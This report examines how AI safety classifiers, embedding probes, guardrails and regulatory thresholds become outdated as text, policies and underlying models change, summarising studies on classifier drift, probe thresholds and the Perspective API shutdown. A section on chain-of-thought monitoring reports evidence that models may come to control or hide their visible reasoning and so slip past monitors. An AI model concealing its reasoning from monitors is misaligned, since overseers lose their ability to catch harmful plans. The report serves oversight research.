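A safety classifier is a model that labels text or other content as harmful or acceptable. The facts it depends on are harder to record in a register than the law behind a rule, because they come from the examples its developers trained it on. But a classifier is easier to experiment on, because researchers can change one thing around it and count its mistakes on test cases that people have already labelled.

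### How developers build a classifier, and what can change

Suppose a newspaper wants software to block abusive comments. Its staff mark several thousand old comments as abusive or acceptable under the house rules. A developer uses these labels to train a model that gives new comments higher scores the more they resemble the abusive ones. The developer picks a threshold, perhaps one that wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable comments. From then on, the threshold works much like the lender's 620.

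Some classifiers read the text of a comment. Others, called probes, use the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes the text. These numbers form a list, often hundreds or thousands long, called an embedding or an activation. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which takes very little extra computation. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, notes that developers can easily reuse a text-reading classifier with a different language model, whereas a probe depends on one particular version of a model.

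Let x be a comment, y its correct label and z = f(x) the numbers that a language model f produces from it. Three things can change:

- **The text.** People use new insults or pick new targets, so P(x) changes.
- **The policy.** The newspaper bans something it used to allow, so P(y | x) changes.
- **The underlying model.** Somebody replaces f, so a probe receives different numbers for the same comment, although the correct label is the same.

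A change in the text is a form of data drift, and a change in policy is a form of concept drift. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) calls them virtual and real drift. The two can overlap, for example when an ordinary word becomes a slur.

A newspaper that uses someone else's classifier also gets the policy built into it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which applies its own list of harms unless the operator replaces that list.

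### Old training data and newer comments

Researchers usually test a classifier on comments picked at random from the same period as its training data, so the test cannot show how the classifier ages. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) ran this test on five collections of social media posts, then trained classifiers on the oldest 70% of each collection and tested them on the newest 15%. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are abusive) with recall (the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags).

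| Collection | Period | F1, random test | F1, newest posts | Loss | Loss per year of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The fifth collection, in English, covers only ten days and showed a loss of 0.5. The yearly figures probably understate how fast classifiers age, because the gap between training and test posts is shorter than the whole period. They also vary too much for any single rate to be useful to a newspaper. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Chinese classifier may have aged slowly because its posts cover only one kind of abuse.

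One result suggests that the large drop in English scores came from the old training data, not from harder test posts. The researchers asked a general language model whether each post was abusive. It scored 64.3 on the random test and 71.5 on the newest posts, where it beat the classifier they had trained for the task.

Justen and colleagues had better data for studying a filter in use. They used 256,173 comments sent to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had read every comment before publication and rejected about 6.6%. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year only and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, then tested both month by month.

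In November 2019 the older classifier scored 65.5 and the other 69.3. By June 2020 their scores had fallen to 47.3 and 57.2. Words such as "lockdown" had become common in the comments, and the older classifier did especially badly from March. Its lack of the newest comments explains only part of its 18-point fall, because the other classifier also lost 12 points. The gap between the two is a better estimate of that effect, and it grew from about 4 points to 10. The same article cites an Italian study by Florio and colleagues (2020), whose two classifiers lost 23 and 28 points within six months of testing.

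Testing a classifier on comments older than its training data may make it look more durable than it is. Justen and colleagues found little or no loss when they trained on later comments and tested on earlier ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that, for language models in general, errors grow faster towards later years than towards earlier ones. However, in *ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian tweets, a model trained on recent data scored above 88 on tweets from 2020 to 2022 but only in the mid-50s to mid-60s on those from 2013 to 2015.

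### A change that the overall measure missed

A newspaper could look for such changes by comparing this month's comments with last year's. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested in *DriftGuard* whether that would be enough. They trained a small classifier on earlier comments from news websites, applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017, and used seven measures to compare the new comments with the old.

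| Measure | Change | Alarm? | Needs people's labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall text: distance between the character patterns (0 if identical) | 0.078 | No | No |
| Share of comments attacking a group's identity | +3.3 points | Yes | Yes |
| Average identity-attack score | +0.031 | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier's uncertainty | +0.007 | No | No |
| Average toxicity score from the classifier | −0.001 | No | No |
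| Share of comments flagged as toxic | −0.1 points | No | No |
| Share of comments that are toxic but missed | +1.2 points | Yes | Yes |

The comments looked much the same as before, but more of them attacked people for their identity, and the classifier missed more of the toxic ones. Every alarm relied on human labels, and the four measures that software can calculate alone raised none.

The overall measure raised no alarm in either experiment, partly because Xin and colleagues set its threshold at 0.30. In the second experiment, they moved a classifier to a different collection, which included hate speech that people had deliberately written to be hard to detect, and the measure reached only 0.28. A lower threshold might have worked better. The researchers describe their thresholds as choices for these experiments, not universal values.

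They then updated the classifier with 800 recent comments, giving priority to toxic comments it was likely to miss, attacks on identity groups, acceptable comments it was likely to flag, and borderline cases. Recall on toxic comments rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, which cut the number missed from about 500 to 400. An update with 800 random comments, half of them toxic, raised recall to only 85.0%. Both updates included a new threshold chosen on recent comments, so some of the improvement over the old classifier may be due to the threshold rather than the training.

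The targeted update raised recall on the deliberately difficult collection from 71.1% to 85.2%. Accuracy rose much less, from 55.7% to 60.1%, and F1 hardly changed. The updated classifier caught more hate speech mainly by flagging more content overall, whether hateful or not.

### A changed model under the same classifier

Operators regularly replace or adjust language models, and a probe may stay behind. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. They trained a classifier on embeddings from one model, scaled each embedding z to length 1, and left the classifier alone while they disturbed the embeddings of the test comments:

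z′ = (z + ε) / |z + ε|, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here ε is random noise, and σ is its typical size in each dimension. With no noise, the classifier's c-statistic was between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than 5% while σ was under 0.01. When σ was 0.028, it was about 0.50, no better than chance.

The classifier remained confident as its accuracy fell. Its average confidence started at 85% and was still 73% when only 51.7% of its answers were right, so an operator watching that average would have seen a modest fall. Of its mistakes, 72% came with more than 80% confidence, and its answers with 90% confidence were right 56% of the time.

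The classifier computes a total s = w·z + b, where z is the input, w holds the weights and b is a constant. It then estimates the chance that a comment is toxic as 1 / (1 + e^−s), so it is confident when s is far from zero in either direction. Adding noise ε to z changes s by w·ε, which can move s from well above zero to well below it. The classifier then gives the wrong answer with about as much confidence as before.

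The noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe σ = 0.02 as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree. But their formula adds noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions, so the noise's total length is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, or 60% of the embedding's length, and it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also report a similar collapse after shifting every embedding by the same amount in one direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift should move all the totals almost equally and leave the ranking intact. They acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may behave differently and that the size of real drift is unknown.

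Duan measured real changes in 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update. After quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run, only 1.9% of the probes lost 0.05 or more of their c-statistic. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, caused losses that large in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about 14% of the probes below 0.70. The typical loss from fine-tuning was only 0.04 to 0.06, far smaller than Sahoo's collapse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast. Fine-tuning a model on 256 examples of refusing requests lowered its probes' scores by 8.1 points.

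In Duan's tests, the information had usually survived in a different form. Probes retrained on the changed model recovered 98% of the lost performance. An easier repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and calculated how to convert the new version's numbers into the old version's. In a test of 216 probes, this repaired all 111 that had gone stale.

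#### When the ranking survives but the threshold does not

Duan mainly measured the c-statistic, which cannot reveal a misplaced threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested the threshold. In 18 tests, they set each probe to flag 1% of acceptable prompts, then replaced the model with a later published version. The share of acceptable prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

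In the worst case, a probe's false alarm rate on Mistral-7B rose from 1.0% to 15.1% when the researchers moved from the base model to the instruction-tuned version, while its c-statistic fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. On a different update of the same model family, the probe's detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%, while the c-statistic fell from 0.978 to 0.973. EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, failed in much the same way.

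A small shift has a large effect because the threshold is in the tail of the scores. Suppose the scores of acceptable prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and the probe flags 15%. The ranking is unchanged because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed too.

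Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 probes reading different layers of the models. A check based on ranking found 1.9% of the damaged probes. A check that estimated the new false-alarm rate from the average and spread of stored acceptable prompts found 92% of them and correctly cleared 90% of the undamaged probes. A general test for any change in the scores, similar in purpose to the lenders' population stability index, found 97% of the damaged probes but cleared only 54% of the undamaged ones.

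As a simple repair, the researchers ran 1,000 stored acceptable prompts through the new model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. This brought false alarms back to the target without new labels, but it did not always restore detection. On the instruction-following Mistral model, the classifier caught 35% of harmful prompts after the repair, compared with 40% before the update.

The models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current ones. Eight of the eleven failures came from one half of the tests, in which the researchers followed no fixed rule for choosing the updates and gave instruction-following models plain text instead of the usual chat format. In the other half, three of nine tests failed.

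### A changed policy

A classifier can also be wrong because its operator and developer want different things. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested three ready-made classifiers against a written policy that none of them was built for, using two collections of exchanges between users and an AI model. A language model labelled which exchanges broke the policy, and its labels matched people's about 92% of the time on one collection and 93% on the other. The classifiers matched that model's labels on 79% to 93% of exchanges.

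The researchers added a correction layer to the classifiers instead of retraining them. Probes in this layer use a classifier's internal numbers to estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by missing harm, and another handles "unsafe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by blocking something acceptable. The layer reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right.

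The layer raised agreement to between 92% and 94.5% and caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful exchanges that the classifiers had let through. It also blocked more acceptable exchanges in three of the six combinations of classifier and collection. In the worst of these, the share blocked rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

One test resembled a rule change because the policy included a clause that two of the classifiers had never learned. The clause treated an AI's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. On one collection, these two classifiers caught such cases about 12 points less often than other violations. The layer reduced the difference to less than 2 points there, but a gap remained on the other collection. The third classifier had been trained on such cases. It already caught 91% of them on the first collection and gained nothing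 from the layer.

The layer learns a policy from labelled examples, so each policy change requires new labels. Some newer classifiers instead receive the policy as written instructions each time they run, which would avoid relabelling if they followed the instructions. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports that existing models often recognise risky content but do not reliably apply a changed policy to it.

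Sandoval and Topcu also used the layer as a monitor that raised an alarm when its estimates of likely mistakes went up. Such a monitor cannot detect a new policy. If the newspaper bans something tomorrow, the comments, the classifier and the estimates stay the same, so no alarm goes off until somebody supplies new labels. Australia's penalty program likewise had no way to detect that Parliament had changed "must" to "may".

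#### How far the maintenance worked

The monitor is meant to detect changes in the text. To test it, Sandoval and Topcu added to recorded traffic exchanges from one kind of harm that had been held back from the layer's training, gradually raising its share from zero towards 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new harm had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic.

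After an alarm, the researchers labelled about 300 fresh exchanges, retrained the layer and accepted it if its detection and wrongful-blocking rates were each within 5 points of the earlier standard. If it failed, they labelled more exchanges. They accepted a new layer in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, typically after 600 labels, and in 87 when they used all available data.

"Repaired" overstates the change in some of these cases. The new layer caught more harm than the old one in only 44 of the 79, and the median gain of 1.4 points was smaller than the test's uncertainty of 3 to 7 points. Some of the old layers may already have been within the tolerance.

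The monitor did worse when one kind of harm followed another. After each repair, the researchers updated its baseline of normal traffic to include the latest harm, much as Howard's auditors get used to mistakes. In two of five such sequences, the monitor never raised an alarm for a later campaign, which involved fraud in one case and material harm in the other.

### Which monitors noticed

| What changed | Noticed | Stayed quiet |
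|---|---|---|
| News comments from a later year | Identity attacks; toxic comments missed | Overall text; uncertainty; average score; share flagged |
| Deliberately difficult comments | Uncertainty; average score; share flagged; toxic comments missed | Overall text |
| Random noise in embeddings | Ranking of labelled comments | Average confidence, which fell only modestly |
| Published model updates | False-alarm rate estimated from stored prompts | Ranking of labelled prompts |
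| New kinds of harm in recorded traffic | Estimated mistakes, in all 100 single campaigns | The same measure, in two later campaigns |

The results conflict on how well uncertainty, confidence and ranking reveal problems. Uncertainty rose sharply on the difficult comments but barely on the 2017 ones, which suggests that it reveals text unlike anything in the training data but not a gradual shift within familiar text. Ranking measures detected a collapse but missed a misplaced threshold. The measures that worked most consistently counted or estimated one specific kind of mistake, such as missed toxicity or false alarms.

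An operator can use stored acceptable prompts to check false alarms after a model update, without labelling anything new. Measuring missed harm takes far more labelling. About half of the 2017 comments in Xin and colleagues' test were toxic, so finding 200 toxic examples meant labelling about 400 comments. At the German newspaper's rejection rate, it would mean labelling about 3,000.

### Laboratory drift and drift in use

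The simulated drift was sometimes too severe and sometimes too orderly. Sahoo's noise was far more destructive than most of the real updates Duan tested. Sandoval and Topcu added one kind of harm at a time on a fixed schedule, whereas the pandemic changed the German newspaper's comments within weeks and brought many new topics at once.

Shire and Kim used real published models, but they assumed, without showing, that an operator would leave an old probe and threshold running on a new model. Of these data, the newspaper comments are closest to what a filter in use would process, because they arrived in their natural order and the moderators' decisions were real.

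The newspaper's moderators read every comment, so the researchers knew which ones the classifier had wrongly accepted or rejected. If software blocked comments without anyone reading them, the newspaper would have the same problem of selective labels as the lender. It could learn about missed abuse from readers' complaints, but it would learn about wrongly blocked comments only if their writers appealed or somebody checked a random sample.

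## AI guardrails and rules in use that have outlived an assumption

A guardrail is a classifier, filter or instruction used to block, flag or limit what an AI model does. Related rules determine which text a developer trains a model on and which models a regulator watches closely. The people who run these rules seldom test them as carefully as Shire and Kim tested their probes. But for some of the rules, there are records of the assumptions behind them and of what people did when those assumptions weakened.

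### A word list made for search suggestions

C4 is a collection of English web pages used to train language models such as T5. Its makers started with a copy of the web saved by the non-profit Common Crawl in April 2019, then deleted every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

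The list was originally used to keep a search engine from suggesting certain words, where a wrongly listed word did little harm because users could still type it. Using the same list to delete whole pages from training data added the assumption that a single listed word makes a page unsuitable for training.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion words and punctuation marks (21%), so the deleted pages were on average about three times as long as the ones that stayed. Because a single listed word is enough to delete a page, longer pages are more likely to be deleted.

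The researchers also sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Groups of mostly sexual pages made up only 31% of the sample, and others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The list had removed an estimated 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. These estimates come from a program that learned dialects from tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, and some explicit pages may just share slang with those tweets. But rough labels probably don't account for all of the nearly sevenfold gap between African American and White-aligned English.

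Dodge and colleagues recommended against filtering web text with word lists and published the version of C4 without that step. It is hard to establish how many developers still use such lists, partly because, as the same researchers noted, developers rarely document large web collections thoroughly. The standard C4 is already missing the pages the list removed, so a team that trains on it uses filtered text even if it never runs the list.

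*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes another list put to a new use. To filter adult content from a web collection, it used a blocklist that schools use to control internet access. The list's maintainer updates it two or three times a week, so it was much more up to date than the C4 list. But it also covers sites where users may post adult material, including several social networks. A school may reasonably block a whole social network, but a developer collecting examples of everyday language might want to keep most of it.

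### A toxicity score that is about to disappear

Perspective API is a free service that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, some from newspapers' comment sections. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will end on 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen.

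*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API, Jigsaw's service for scoring the toxicity of text. Some of the assumptions behind the score were doubtful from the start. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment partly by how likely it was to make people leave a discussion, but when an experiment removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds, they spent less time there. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse after that point had no effect on the score. Its published documentation did not mention this limit.

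Users often treated scores above a cut-off such as 0.7 as toxic. Jigsaw had scaled the scores against a set of comments in which half were toxic, which is far from what most websites receive. Suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that balanced set really were toxic. At the German newspaper whose moderators rejected 6.6% of comments, the same score would mean a much smaller chance:

odds = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.066 / 0.934) ≈ 0.165

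chance = 0.165 / 1.165 ≈ 14%

The first fraction is the evidence from the comment's wording, and the second is the odds that any given comment is abusive. If toxic comments are of the same kind in both places, as the calculation assumes, the newspaper would block about six acceptable comments for each abusive one at that score.

The cut-off could also become outdated even if nobody changed it, because Jigsaw retrained the model behind the score. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 test by Pozzobon and colleagues in which a later version of the service moved about 10,000 entries in a standard collection of prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on one safety test changed. The lender would face the same problem if its credit scores shifted by 15 points and its cut-off stayed at 620.

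Retraining made sense because of new slurs and coded language. But users could not choose a fixed version, and Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group and said it could not cover them all there.

Developers used Perspective to filter training text in 29 of the papers and to help evaluate language models in 61. If they use it for both on the same model, the evaluation will miss the filter's mistakes. Perspective tended to overrate the toxicity of African American English, so a filter based on it would remove too much text in that dialect, and a later evaluation using the same score would rate the model better for lacking it.

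Anyone who depends on Perspective now needs another tool and a new cut-off. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and higher limits in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to save their scores before the shutdown, along with the query date, the cut-off and, if they know it, the version. They have published scores for 5.9 million texts. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise downloadable models with clear version numbers.

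At least one maker of forum software, Discourse, has told its users to move to general language models. Sieve's *Migrate from Google Perspective API* offers an easier route, a replacement that accepts the same requests, so many customers need to change only one web address in their code. But a customer who changes nothing else will keep a cut-off of 0.7 and apply it to a score from a different model.

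### Visible reasoning as a safeguard

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers run a second model that reads this text for signs of harmful plans. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching a model's actions and answers alone. The safeguard relies on the assumption that the text contains enough of the reasoning that leads to the action.

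Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote that assumption down early. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described visible reasoning as an opportunity for safety that might be fragile. The researchers asked developers to consider how their choices in building models affected it.

By March 2026 the evidence was fairly reassuring. OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly poor at controlling what their visible reasoning contained, even when asked to, and that they got worse at it with further training after the initial stage. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding good results, and with training on text that other models wrote. It also found that models that are better at predicting text can do more without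 visible reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because "can increase" allows for cases where training reduces control. But anyone who had used the March result to justify relying on visible reasoning would have had to re-examine that decision within eight months. OpenAI describes the ability to monitor its models as a core pillar of its safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

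Government testers found the same trend. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change, and warned that its foundations could erode. UK AISI then tracked the relevant properties in models it tested before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. These tests measure the conditions for good monitoring, not how much harmful behaviour monitors have missed in ordinary use. Nobody can count those misses directly, for the same reason that the lender cannot count its wrong refusals.

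According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers report on chain-of-thought monitorability to the EU's AI Office under the code of practice for general-purpose models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks chain-of-thought monitoring into a chain of five conditions and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators raise an alarm together, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Few legacy rules have had their assumptions laid out this way.

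Another response tries to make the assumption true again. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer, as measured by mutual information (how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer). The method needs no labels or monitor, and it helped all three models in which researchers had deliberately weakened the link between reasoning and answer. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that nobody had tampered with. Deliberate damage may be easier to undo than a gradual loss that comes with greater ability, so the method still has to be shown to work on the strongest models.

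### The software around an agent

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its working memory. Anthropic engineers have observed that every component of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do on its own. One example is the periodic memory resets, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed but Claude Opus 4.5 did not.

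A harness for building whole applications shows how engineers can find such parts. An Anthropic engineer had a planning agent write a specification, a second agent build the application feature by feature in "sprints", and a third test each sprint. On a request for a video game maker, the three agents cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but they produced a game that worked, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls.

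The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. Cutting many parts at once made the results worse and did not show which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing them one at a time. In the meantime Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and with that model the sprints turned out to be unnecessary. Without the planner, though, the building agent attempted too little. The testing agent still helped on tasks near the limit of the model's ability but wasted money on easier ones, so the engineer kept a single round of testing at the end.

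The lender can delete its branch 14 rule in a copy of its program, but it would have to wait two years for loans to default before it knew whether the deletion was wise. The engineer, by contrast, saw a result within hours, and the cost C in the earlier condition for a worthwhile review was small. The conclusions still rest on a few applications and partly on one person's judgement of their quality.

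Anthropic recommends retesting these assumptions at every step change in ability, guided by the question "what can I stop doing?" Asking this helps developers find parts that a better model no longer needs, but not limits that a better model has made too weak. For a guardrail, becoming too weak is more dangerous than becoming unnecessary. It is also harder to notice, because a redundant memory reset adds cost and delay to every run, while a weak security limit causes no problems until it fails.

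Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a safeguard that does not depend on a guess about the model's ability. Agents often need credentials, such as a digital key to a company's code. Giving an agent a key with few permissions assumes that the model cannot do much harm with it, which may stop being true as models become more capable. The engineers instead stored the keys outside the environment where the model's code runs. This rule still assumes that the separation holds. SpamAssassin's better date rule similarly made no assumption about the current year.

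### A test score and a legal threshold

Companies and regulators can also tie rules to a model's score on a test. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test, described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. People could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

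If a company had decided in March to add extra controls only for models scoring above 50%, the rule would at first have covered none of the leading models. Eight months later it would have covered the best models from two rival developers, and would no longer have served its purpose of separating unusual models from ordinary leading ones. A cut-off of 80% would have been no more stable, because GPT-6.2 Astra scores below 80% on one set-up and above it on the other.

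This cut-off probably became outdated faster than most. The test's designers wanted tasks that people could do and models could not, so scores had to start near zero and had a long way to rise. A cut-off based on a more ordinary ability might last longer.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reprints, presumes without a test that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such a model can count as posing a systemic risk. The rule assumes that computing power is a reasonable stand-in for capability, and that unusual capability begins at about 10²⁵ operations.

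The second half of that assumption was becoming outdated before anyone enforced the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

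A fixed threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. Cheaper hardware lets ordinary developers cross it, so the law covers more models that are unremarkable for their time. Better algorithms let developers achieve the same with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year (an invented rate), then after three years a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model with 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³, operations, far below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt the unremarkable models, but it would also exempt more of the efficient ones.

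The Act's drafters expected some of this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission must also add benchmarks and other indicators, which could help with efficient models, though ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a benchmark cut-off would need changing often.

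This is a better design than the American $10,000 cash-reporting rule. But Article 51 sets no date for a review, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. One argument for waiting is that developers need to know in advance which rules will apply to a model that takes months to train.

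### Whether new models force old rules into review

A COBOL program can run for 30 years without anything forcing its owner to ask why a condition is there. Developers replace AI models within months, so one might expect them to review the rules around those models regularly.

There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's engineers discovered that the memory resets were useless by running the old harness on a new model, and each release gave them a reason to try removing something else. UK AISI tests models before release. Jigsaw's closure of Perspective has made publishers and researchers look at a tool that many had stopped thinking about. The reasons behind these rules are also recent, and most of the people who know them still work in the field, unlike the lender's retired analyst.

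But the same cases show people carrying rules forward. The resets were in the harness when Opus 4.5 arrived, and a company with less interest in testing could have left them there. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service offers a "latest" model that may change while keeping the same name, as Perspective's did. The C4 word list, a rule about search suggestions, also shaped UnifiedQA, a question-answering system that other researchers built by training T5 further, without needing to see the list.

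Shire and Kim assumed that operators leave old thresholds in place. Sieve's advertised one-line replacement is modest evidence for this, since a vendor has little reason to advertise an easy switch unless customers want one.

On this evidence, a new model prompts people to review what breaks, costs money or interests them. Anthropic sells the models and had engineers whose job was to improve the harness. A bank that builds a loan assistant on someone else's model has neither advantage, and SR 26-2's guidance on checking models doesn't cover generative AI. The bank's engineers would probably test whether the assistant still works after a model update and leave the filters alone, as a COBOL team does when it tests a new program against the old one.

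### Counting a guardrail's age in model generations

It is better to measure a guardrail's age in changes to the model it depends on since the guardrail was last tested than in years. The memory resets were only months old, but they were out of date after one model generation.

Take the lender's 620, with a 2% chance of going stale in any year, and compare it with a guardrail that has a 20% chance of going stale whenever its model changes. That is lower than the failure rate in even the stricter half of Shire and Kim's tests. If the operator changes the model three times a year, the chance that the guardrail is stale after one year is

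1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The lender's rule would take about 33 years to reach the same figure. A yearly review would be more than frequent enough for that rule, but it would come too late for about half of such guardrails.

What counts as a generation depends on the guardrail:

| Guardrail or rule | What to count |
|---|---|
| Probe that reads a model's internal numbers | Changes to that model, including further training |
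| Monitor that reads visible reasoning | New versions of the model it watches |
| Part of an agent's harness | New models running in the harness |
| Cut-off on an outside company's score | Retrainings of the model behind the score |
| Legal threshold for advanced models | New leading models from any developer |

Fine-tuning damaged far more of Duan's probes than quantisation did. A developer's version numbers may not reflect how much a change matters to a probe, because a small update to a model's training can matter more than a new name does.

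The count misses changes unrelated to models, such as a new statute or the pandemic's arrival in the German newspaper's comments. To catch those, an operator needs scheduled reviews and someone who follows changes in the law.

An operator also has to know that the model has changed, and Perspective's users often did not. They could have found out by scoring the same few hundred comments every month. If a comment's score moves, the model has changed, and the cut-off was set for an earlier version.

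## Warning signals that would reveal a stale rule

An organisation with hundreds of rules cannot examine them all at once, so it needs a way to choose which to examine first. Outsiders and accidents exposed most of the stale rules in the cases above, although the organisations' own files often contained traces of the problem. The table lists seven warning signals that a lender or a benefit office could watch for. A rule "fires" when a case meets its condition and the system acts on it.

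| Signal | What to measure | Who has the data | What it could catch | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints grouped by cause | Complaints about each rule, and the share upheld | Complaints and appeals staff | Wrong decisions that people can recognise | Correct but unpopular rules; a burst of press coverage |
| Staff overrides and workarounds | How often staff reverse a rule, and why; cases re-entered with changed details | Front-line managers; system logs | Rules that no longer fit the cases | Tiresome rules that the law requires |
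| Rules that never or always fire | Each rule's weekly firings, compared with its past | IT department | Unused rules; rules whose inputs have changed | Seasonal rules; rules for rare emergencies |
| No named owner or cited authority | Blank entries in a list of rules | Whoever keeps the list | Rules whose reason is lost | Sound rules with poor paperwork |
| Law changed, code unchanged | Amendments with no matching code change | Lawyers and programmers, separately | Rules like Australia's automatic cancellations | Amendments that need no new code |
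| Gap between overall and subgroup results | Error rates for each group | Analysts, or only a statistics office | Errors that an average hides | Chance differences in small groups |
| Outside questions that nobody can answer | Requests for an explanation still open after a month | Press, complaints and information-request staff | Rules that nobody now understands | Vague questions; short-staffed offices |

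### Evidence from hospital alerts

Hospitals provide the best evidence on the first three signals. Their record systems contain rules that trigger alerts for doctors and nurses, such as a reminder that a patient is due for a blood test. The systems log each alert, and staff can override it and type a reason.

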